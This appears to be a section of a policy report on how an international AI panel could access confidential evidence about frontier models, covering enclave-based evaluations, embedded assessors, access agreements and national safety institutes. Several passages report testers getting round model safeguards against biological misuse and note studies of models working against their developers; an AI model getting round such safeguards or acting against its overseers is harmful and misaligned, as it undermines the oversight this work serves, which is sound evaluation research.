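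The first tests with real secrets took place in August 2026, when AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and then Singapore's safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. The questions covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's questions concerned harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's responses.

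This is much closer to what a panel would need, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge important gaps. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to inspect everything. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

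Google therefore owned the model, operated the cloud and helped check that the cloud was secure. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the machine's operator, but here the operator was Google, the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. A panel could reduce this problem by using a different company's cloud and having an independent party verify the attestation.

The pilot was also small, with the model running on a single H100, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues describe secure clusters big enough for those models as the next step. The earlier pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster might reveal proprietary information.

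More evidence may follow. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

### How much does a score reveal?

In the August test, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its own staff graded them, so they saw full answers to hazardous questions. The panel's enclave would be stricter if it released only a score, but then a program inside it would have to do the grading. That is easy for multiple-choice questions. To grade laboratory instructions, the enclave would need a second AI model, and the biologists would have to check beforehand that its grades agreed with theirs.

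The strictness would bring a precise guarantee. If the program marks each of the 200 answers right or wrong, the total can take 201 values, from 0 to 200. Information theory measures the most that one such result can carry in bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question:

log₂(201) ≈ 7.7 bits

A page of 3,000 characters, stored at eight bits per character, can hold 24,000 bits. A single score can hold less than one character, so even if a malicious programmer had designed it to smuggle out a secret, it could not contain the model's weights or a pathogen recipe. This limit applies only to the score itself, so the enclave must also block other signals, such as a running time that varies with the secret.

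The guarantee weakens as the panel asks for more. Ten scores can carry up to about 77 bits, and a separate mark for each question up to 200. Someone could also work out the mark for one question by running all 200, running the other 199, and comparing the totals. If the model answers consistently, the difference shows whether it got that question right. Published totals can reveal individual results in the same way. If the enclave releases free text, a single paragraph could contain the instructions it was supposed to keep in.

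A large enough set of numbers can also reveal technical secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigned to its outputs.

The developer could learn from scores as well. If it sent ten versions of its model through the enclave, it could see which changes in training lowered the score and keep the version that did best, without reading a question. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the one that scored highest. The panel should therefore limit the number of runs in advance and record every run.

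A yes-or-no answer on whether a model gives novices dangerous help is only one bit of information, but it could delay a release worth billions of dollars. The developer may therefore object to what a score reveals, even though the calculation shows that a score can carry little information.

A single score may also give the panel too little information. If the model got 20 of 200 questions right, it might lack the knowledge or it might have refused to answer. The program could help the panel distinguish these cases by counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. There are 20,301 ways to divide 200 answers among those three groups, so the result would carry at most 14.3 bits, which is fewer than seven bits more than the score alone.

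### Is it the right model, and are the files complete?

Attestation shows which code ran, but not whether the developer supplied the right model. If the developer loaded a version with extra safety training and later sold a version without it, the enclave would run the agreed program correctly and produce an accurate score for the wrong model. More generally, OpenMined has noted that outside evaluators may lack the access to verify that the system in use is the one they tested.

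Hashes recorded in advance could help the panel detect changes to models and test files. On the day training ended, the developer would compute a hash of the model's weights and deposit it with an outside body, such as a safety institute. The hash would not reveal the weights. When the model later entered the enclave, the agreed program would compute the hash again. If it matched the deposited one, the panel would know that nobody had changed the model since. The developer could do the same with each test file when the test finished, which would make it hard to edit an embarrassing transcript unnoticed before the panel saw it.

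But a developer can deposit the hash of a misleading file, so a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since then. Even a trivial update to the model would produce a completely different hash, with no indication of whether the change mattered.

To help show that customers are using the model the panel tested, the developer could run its public service in an enclave too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. With a similar policy, the panel could check whether the approved model was the one it had tested. The panel could also compare statistical patterns in the two models' behaviour, an option that Brundage and colleagues include in their plan for more thorough audits. For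 example, it might send the same thousand harmless questions to both models and look for differences. The panel could only make this comparison once the model was on sale, and harmless answers might not reveal a small difference in dangerous knowledge.

Missing files are harder to detect than altered ones. If the developer registered every biological test before running it, a registered test with no results would stand out. A test that it never registered would leave no gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to look for such omissions:

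- comparing what a company has published with its internal documents
- taking random samples from its logs
- protecting and paying whistleblowers
- tracking the use of its computing power, to find models or tests that the company did not disclose.

They concede that tracking computing power is technically difficult. In January 2026 they estimated that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and that the auditors would still have to assume that the company was not actively deceiving them. They judged that ruling out serious deception was not feasible at the time.

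At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways to verify claims about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. One was recomputation, in which a checker repeats part of a calculation to see whether it gives the recorded result. Another was the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

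A panel with a small budget could begin with a rule that Brundage and colleagues take from financial auditing: if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. For example, if the biologists received a summary of the novice test but not the transcripts, the panel could report that the developer had withheld them and lower its confidence in the result, provided the access agreement let it disclose the refusal.

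## Who would be let in, and what would bind them?

If a developer lets two biologists into a data room, someone first has to choose them, check them and write the contract that governs what they may repeat. The developer could instead admit the whole panel, or an outside assessor who reports to it.

### The panel, a subgroup or an assessor

If a developer let in all 40 members of the UN panel, they could debate the evidence as equals, and nobody would have to endorse a sentence on a colleague's word. But probably only a few of them could judge a laboratory procedure. They also come from at least 20 countries, because no more than two may share a nationality. The developer would have to trust all 40 with its secrets so that the panel could answer one question.

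A subgroup of two biologists and a statistician would be much easier to vet than the full panel of 40. But the other 37 members would have to approve a conclusion without seeing the transcripts behind it. The panel could ask each of the three readers to write down a judgment before they confer, so that the other members would at least learn whether the readers disagreed. The readers need not be members, since the panel may consult outside experts.

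An assessor is an organisation that already examines AI systems professionally. One of the best known is METR, an American nonprofit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A panel would find it hard to negotiate with four companies at once, and an assessor that has had access to all four companies' models can compare them.

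Assessors can also stay for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies whether AI models work against their developers and sells that expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound for risks that depend on a company's daily procedures. It matters less for the question about novices and biological weapons, which a biologist could largely answer from a finished test file.

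This arrangement would be convenient, but the panel would get an account of the evidence instead of the evidence itself. It could keep some control by writing the assessor's questions and requiring an answer to each one.

### METR's access to Anthropic

The closest existing arrangement is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as staff. None of these assessors reports to an international panel, so the terms they work under are only an analogy for a panel's.

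In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Evaluators would see safety information too hazardous or commercially sensitive to release, and would publish their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

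The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six people at METR employee-like access, except to customer data, communications protected by lawyer-client privilege and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic considers architecture details likely to leak, because evaluators also work with other companies, and usually of little relevance to risk analysis. Staff can share them with explicit approval when they are relevant. The six work under a binding contract, and METR keeps their work separate from its other employees, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. A panel could separate its readers from its other members in the same way.

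Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, it decides what to show them and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require deletions in certain categories. METR has the highest level, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those at the middle level. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it alone decides whether a passage falls into one of the deletion categories. METR may say publicly what access it had.

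These terms are better than the earlier ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under the old rules. The review disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it or deleted any part of it. Anthropic deleted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review was fairly critical. According to 春夏冬, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. The unused veto is only mildly reassuring, because reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft before anyone objects.

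The developer's right to delete evidence has mattered more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the deletions had occurred.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, provides the closest precedent for the novice question. It reviewed the chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons, and that the risk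 from new kinds of weapon was low but quite uncertain. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut this review too. The case suggests that a few specialists can examine a company's biological evidence in weeks, mostly by reading and asking questions, without working in its offices.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilots cover safeguards, monitoring and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). None centres on biological weapons.

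Two of the assessors have described their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the length and scope of each assessor's work. Mowshowitz's commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes more of Apollo's conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
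|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Scope | Most internal tools and systems, with a few listed exceptions | In the first stage, selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require deletions in agreed categories | OpenAI can request deletion of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request deletion of intellectual property and other non-public information |
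| Right to publish | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees said | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
| Right to describe the limits | The access METR received, and its view of any deletions | The effect of deletions on the conclusions | Each request for more access and OpenAI's answer |

The ban on results about internal-only models would stop a panel from warning governments about an unreleased model. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority would know of any danger, but that committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

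If an OpenAI employee tells an Apollo assessor about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and will set its own priorities there. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks this is more like contract work than independent assessment, and that seems right.

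OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can request delays. A short delay is reasonable if publication would reveal a weakness that criminals could use. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix findings before publication. 春夏冬's description of Anthropic's terms mentions no comparable delay. For the novice question, a two-month delay might mean that the panel's warning came after the model had gone on sale.

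OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

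No law required OpenAI to let anyone in. A panel asking for confidential access today would probably get terms closer to Transluce's six weeks than to METR's position at Anthropic, and might have to work toward better terms from there.

### Who chooses the experts, and who checks them?

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Developers need some check of this kind, but if they can reject people without explanation, they can keep out the biologist most likely to find a flaw. As a compromise, the panel could nominate five biologists and let the developer reject up to two, provided it gives written reasons that the panel may publish.

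A more realistic minimum than government security clearances would be identity and employment checks by a neutral firm, plus training and strict limits on what each reader can open. Governments mostly clear their own citizens and cannot easily check a foreigner's finances, contacts and past, so no single government could vet experts from 20 countries to the same standard, including for spying. A panel that accepted only people with American clearance would lose much of its international character when handling its most important evidence.

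The expert's organisation needs checking too. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models and ran up a substantial bill, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A university biologist probably has weaker defences than METR, which is a good reason to keep notes in the data room rather than on personal laptops.

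Conflicts of interest are harder to define. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, payment from the developer is a problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work, although it would prefer a pooled fund or government money, according to 春夏冬. It has set 15 December 2026 as the target date for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

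The prospect of future money can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might later sell itself to the company it is assessing has an incentive to be lenient.

Some critics also object to social ties between evaluators and developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly answers no, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

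The last point is the most serious because better disclosure would not fix it. The point about friendships is fair, but a rule strict enough to exclude people with such friendships might exclude most people who understand frontier models. A panel has an advantage on the novice question because it needs biologists, and plenty of good ones have never worked with anybody at an AI company.

### The dispute over the UN panel's interests

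The UN panel would enter negotiations with its own independence in dispute. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but in July 2026 Tucker and colleagues at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the preliminary report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. The critics stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come only from opponents of the panel.

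Tucker and colleagues compared how three bodies handle declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its members' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change declare theirs confidentially to a standing committee. For the AI panel, Tucker and colleagues want itemised public declarations and a standing committee with rules on when a member must withdraw. They also want pooled funding, so that no government's money pays for a particular report, and a clear separation between the panel and the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy goals.

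The dispute escalated on 25 September, when the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses (Ahmed, 2026). The article's headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, summarises the UN's reply. The admission is significant, but a conflict can be anything from a shared funder to a personal shareholding. A member whose university receives a grant from an investor in Anthropic has a much weaker motive to favour the company than a member who owns its shares. Public, itemised declarations of interests would let readers tell these cases apart.

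Secrecy makes an undeclared interest more serious because other scientists can't check the evidence and object, as they could with a published study. If a member with a conflict of interest misreads a transcript in a data room, perhaps only one other person outside the company could notice. The member also chooses which passages to copy into the notes, and may learn about an unreleased product in time to trade on the information.

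Confidential declarations of interest may be enough for authors who summarise published papers, but they are poorly suited to people who read evidence that nobody else can see. The UN panel could therefore begin with full public declarations from those few readers, covering grants, shares, consulting, job offers and close personal ties, without waiting for all 40 members to agree on a general rule.

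### Enforcing a nondisclosure agreement across borders

A workable nondisclosure agreement would list what is confidential. A clause covering "all non-public information" might stop the biologists from saying that the test had only 12 participants. The agreement would also need to specify who they can discuss the file with and how long the duty lasts. Five years might be enough for a training method, but instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous indefinitely.

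Limits on later employment reduce the temptation to please a future employer and keep a developer's methods from reaching a competitor through a new recruit. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its protocols. A panel might ask its readers not to work for any frontier developer for a year. That could be hard to enforce in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because state law voids most contracts that stop people from practising their profession. The panel could instead require readers, as a condition of access, to report job talks at once and stop reading while the talks continue.

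Suppose a Brazilian biologist working in Kenya leaked an American developer's trade secret. A California court's judgment would not automatically bind anyone in Kenya, so the developer might have to sue again there. Arbitration would help, since more than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. But arbitration takes time, an academic could never pay what a frontier developer's secrets are worth, and compensation would not make hazardous information secret again.

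The practical sanctions would be professional. The panel could end the biologist's access and publish its finding of a breach, and the biologist's university could agree beforehand to treat a leak as misconduct. These penalties work reasonably well on people who care about their careers, but they do little to deter someone with a stronger motive to leak.

Legal immunity is a further complication for the UN panel. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which both the United States and China have joined, experts on missions for the UN are immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in the course of the mission. This immunity continues after the mission ends, and courts and police may not seize the experts' mission papers. The International Court of Justice held in 1989 that "experts on missions" include people who are not UN employees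 but to whom the UN has entrusted a task. Members of the AI panel would probably qualify, although the resolution that created the panel does not explicitly settle the point.

Companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges, for defamation over remarks in a magazine interview. In a 1999 opinion, the court concluded that the immunity covered those remarks. By the same logic, a developer that sued a panel member over a sentence in an official report might never get a hearing.

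The immunity would not cover a member who sold notes to a competitor, because that is no part of the mission. Because the immunity exists for the UN's benefit, only the Secretary-General can waive it, and a member cannot give it up by signing a contract. The convention requires a waiver when immunity would impede justice and lifting it would not harm the UN's interests. UN regulations also forbid experts on mission from passing on unpublished information they learn through their position, unless the Secretary-General authorises it. A developer would want to decide for itself whether its information could be passed on.

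There are two ways round the problem. The developer could sign its contract with the UN, which normally accepts arbitration in commercial agreements and would take responsibility for its experts. Or the panel could send specialists employed by an outside assessor, who would sign as private individuals and probably have no immunity. Developers would presumably prefer the private specialists, but the panel should hesitate before agreeing, because immunity protects experts who report bad news from lawsuits meant to silence them. Experts writing the International AI Safety Report would lack that protection anyway, because the report is not a UN body.

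### Clauses that let an expert report bad news

Much of an access agreement concerns passes, laptops and liability. A few clauses decide whether the biologists could tell the world that a model was dangerous:

- The list of permitted reasons for deletion excludes unfavourable findings, as Apollo's terms do.
- The neutral person who settles disputes over deletions must decide within days. OpenAI's disputes with Transluce go instead to its executives and then to the foundation's committee.
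- The developer has a fixed time to review a draft, perhaps 20 days, after which the panel may publish. Any extension to fix a weakness has an end date.
- Findings about unreleased models are publishable, at least as a general conclusion without technical detail.
- The experts may take an urgent danger straight to a named government authority, even during the review period.
- Employees may speak to the experts without a company minder, and the developer promises not to punish them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argued in October that recent firings at OpenAI exposed the risks of leaving companies to police themselves.
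- If the developer ends the agreement early, the experts keep the right to publish what they have already found and to report that the developer ended it.
- The experts may say what they asked for, what the developer refused and how the refusal affected their conclusions.

A panel's right to report a refusal reveals few of a developer's secrets and gives the panel some leverage, because a company that expects its refusal to appear in a UN report has a reason to hand over the transcripts. If the panel lacked this right, readers might take its silence to mean that it had seen everything.

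Even this right needs careful drafting, because describing a missing document can reveal a secret. METR found it hard to describe some of the deletions Anthropic had requested without revealing what was deleted. The panel and the developer could agree beforehand on plain labels for each kind of file, such as "test transcripts" or "training records", that the experts would always be allowed to use in public.

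## Could a panel use the access that national safety institutes already have?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly test unreleased models. A panel that worked through these institutes might not have to negotiate with every developer, vet its own biologists or guard its own copy of hazardous files. It would also have to accept any limits that developers and governments place on the institutes.

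### How the institutes get unreleased models

The British institute depends on the goodwill of developers. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government told it to test for harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of human control and capabilities that could help attackers. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any model as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that it still has no legal power to make a company share a model, and they credit its tests before release with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

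CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST. The US government announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Meta had not yet signed in late June, when the White House publicly urged it to do so (Hale 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*).

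President Trump added a separate scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It required officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners". The government would accept duties of confidentiality and nondisclosure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

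The scheme might not help with the question about novices and biological weapons, because models qualify for it based on their cyber capabilities. CAISI's own agreements are a better fit because they cover national security risks more broadly.

Developers learn much more from this testing than the public does. The 2024 agreements provided for feedback on possible safety improvements, and NIST describes the current ones as supporting "voluntary product improvements". NIST's May announcement included no results from any of the 40 evaluations, and it did not specify how long a test usually takes or who else may see the findings. Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that an official said on 3 August that the cyber tests were final but did not immediately explain how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished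 more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (10 September).

### Washington's influence over British testing

Most of the models the British institute tests come from American companies, and in 2026 the US government repeatedly intervened in who could use them. On 12 June the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to be sure of complying. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that the directive showed how allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight. A similar order would also shut out most members of a UN panel, whatever contracts they had signed.

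*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both developers to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September, was the second model in a month that Anthropic did not submit to the institute.

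The administration reversed its request in October, according to an 11 October Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without assured access, which would use up more than half of a 30-day test. A request was enough to cause this gap, without any new law or formal order.

On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would open the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. This could help a panel find testers, but it does not give anyone else the right to use a model that a developer has lent to the institute.

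### Three ways to work with the institutes

Like the institutes, a panel could sign its own agreements with developers. It could then get evidence without going through a government, at least formally. But the panel would need full-time testers, secure computers and a place to keep hazardous results, and its 40 members have other jobs. Developers would also have much less reason to lend a model without safeguards to a small UN office than to CAISI, which is part of a government with classified facilities. And the US government could ask a developer to delay giving the panel access, as it did with Britain.

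A panel would need far fewer resources to receive what the institutes have already found. In its 2023 paper, the UK government promised to share test outcomes with other countries where developers will deploy the models, if the UK institute could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The government also expected the institute's research to inform the International AI Safety Report. The drawback is that the institute has chosen the questions. If it tested whether a model could help a trained microbiologist, the panel would learn little about whether the model could help a novice.

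The panel could instead send its own questions for an institute to run. It would then control what the test measures without holding the model. It would still depend on the institute to run the test properly and on several other parties to allow the release of the results.

### Sending the novice question to an institute

If the panel asked the UK institute how much an unreleased model would help novices make a biological weapon, the institute would first check its agreement with the developer. The agreement might allow tests only for the institute's own purposes. In that case, the institute could adopt the question as its own or ask the developer for permission.

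The panel should settle the study's design before anyone sees a result. It might ask for 120 volunteers, who would each write a laboratory plan for a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Half would use the new model, and half would use search engines and older models. Biologists would grade the plans without knowing which tools each volunteer had used. The panel would also define "substantial help" in advance, perhaps as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of workable plans.

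If 24 of the 60 people with the new model succeeded, against 12 of the other 60, the success rates would be 40% and 20%. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 60) ≈ 0.08

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. The model probably helped, but the test could not establish a benefit of at least ten points. A panel that received only the words "some evidence of uplift" could not tell this result from a much stronger or weaker one.

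Recruiting 120 people might take longer than the testing period. In that case, the institute could ask biologists to grade the model's answers instead, which is quicker but doesn't show whether a novice could follow the answers. The panel would need to know which test the institute had run.

Once the result was ready, originator control, the rule that suppliers of information must consent before anyone passes it on, could stop it. The file on the novice test could contain information from several suppliers:

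- The developer supplied the model and could claim control over its answers.
- The British government may have supplied secret knowledge about weapons, which the institute used to choose realistic tasks.
- Another government may have contributed part of the test, for example if the institute had borrowed tasks from CAISI.

Any of them could refuse. A strict version of the rule also covers whatever the recipient derives from the information, so it could block the transcripts, the two percentages, and even a plain "yes". The institute might not be allowed to say who had refused. The panel would then be unable to see or cite the result, even though the test was well designed and the result was clear.

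Asking developers for consent after the test also biases the evidence that reaches the panel. Suppose institutes tested ten models, each from a different developer, and three gave novices substantial help. If all seven developers with reassuring results agreed to share them, but only one of the other three did, the panel would see one such model in eight instead of three in ten, even though every result it received was accurate.

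The panel could largely avoid this by getting consent before the test begins. The developer would approve a standard form with the success rates, the number of participants, the margin of error and the version of the model, but no laboratory details. It would have to decide before knowing whether the result was embarrassing. The institute could use only unclassified tasks to remove the government's claim over the methods, though it might have to leave out the most realistic tasks. No published description of the institutes' agreements mentions such advance consent for an international panel.

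### What the institutes have tested together

The institutes have some practice working across borders. An international network of them first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission. In the network's first three joint exercises, members mainly compared methods.

| Date | Participants | Models | Tasks | Main result |
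|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The US, UK and Singapore led the work | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, accuracy when summarising supplied text, and use of several languages | Small differences in method could change the scores |
| February 2025 | Singapore led, with the other members except the US | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automated graders did not always agree with people |
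| July 2025 | Singapore and the UK led, with the other members except the US | A mix of open and closed models | Public tests of AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking | Mostly lessons about how to test agents, with little emphasis on the models' scores |

These exercises do not show that the network could share confidential information. Meta had published Llama 3.1 months before the first test, and the other two also appear to have used already available models. The tasks in the third came from public benchmarks. The findings about method are still useful to a panel, because if two institutes can get different scores from the same public model, a panel should be cautious about comparing one institute's result for an unreleased model with another institute's.

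In late 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published reports on both. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. American testers got round Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available methods. They found o1's hacking abilities broadly similar to those of earlier models, except that o1 solved additional cryptography problems.

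Two governments have examined the same unreleased model and published conclusions that named it. But they were close allies, each with its own relationship with the developer, and neither had to pass evidence to a body with members from China or Russia.

### Public findings from restricted tests

The UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus from its genetic material with AI models as with only the internet. It also found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting round the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes of expert time for one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later.

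This is more than most developers publish, and it contains no instructions for making a weapon. A panel can cite it in the ordinary way. But a panel cannot tell from a trend across models whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous. The fivefold rise is also hard to interpret without the underlying success rates, which could have gone from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. And a written plan is only an early step towards a weapon. The panel could reasonably ask the institute for the figures behind the ratio, the biologists' grading rules and the names of the models that the volunteers used, and offer to keep those names confidential.

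The AI Security Institute is freer to be specific about models that anyone can download. It has reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It did not need a developer's permission to obtain either model.

Governments can also influence when findings appear. On 30 November 2026 the institute published a letter on the growing risks of AI because the prime minister asked it to. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning suited the prime minister, who was calling for international action that day. It may well be right, but a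 panel should also want access to findings that aren't politically useful to anyone in government.

### How serious are the objections?

Voluntary access can end, as it did in September. Earlier that month, Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to ask the government whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient or whether it was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A panel that approached the same companies directly today would also depend on voluntary access, and it would have fewer technical staff and no established relationship with them. Working through an institute adds a second party that can refuse, but it makes a first agreement more likely.

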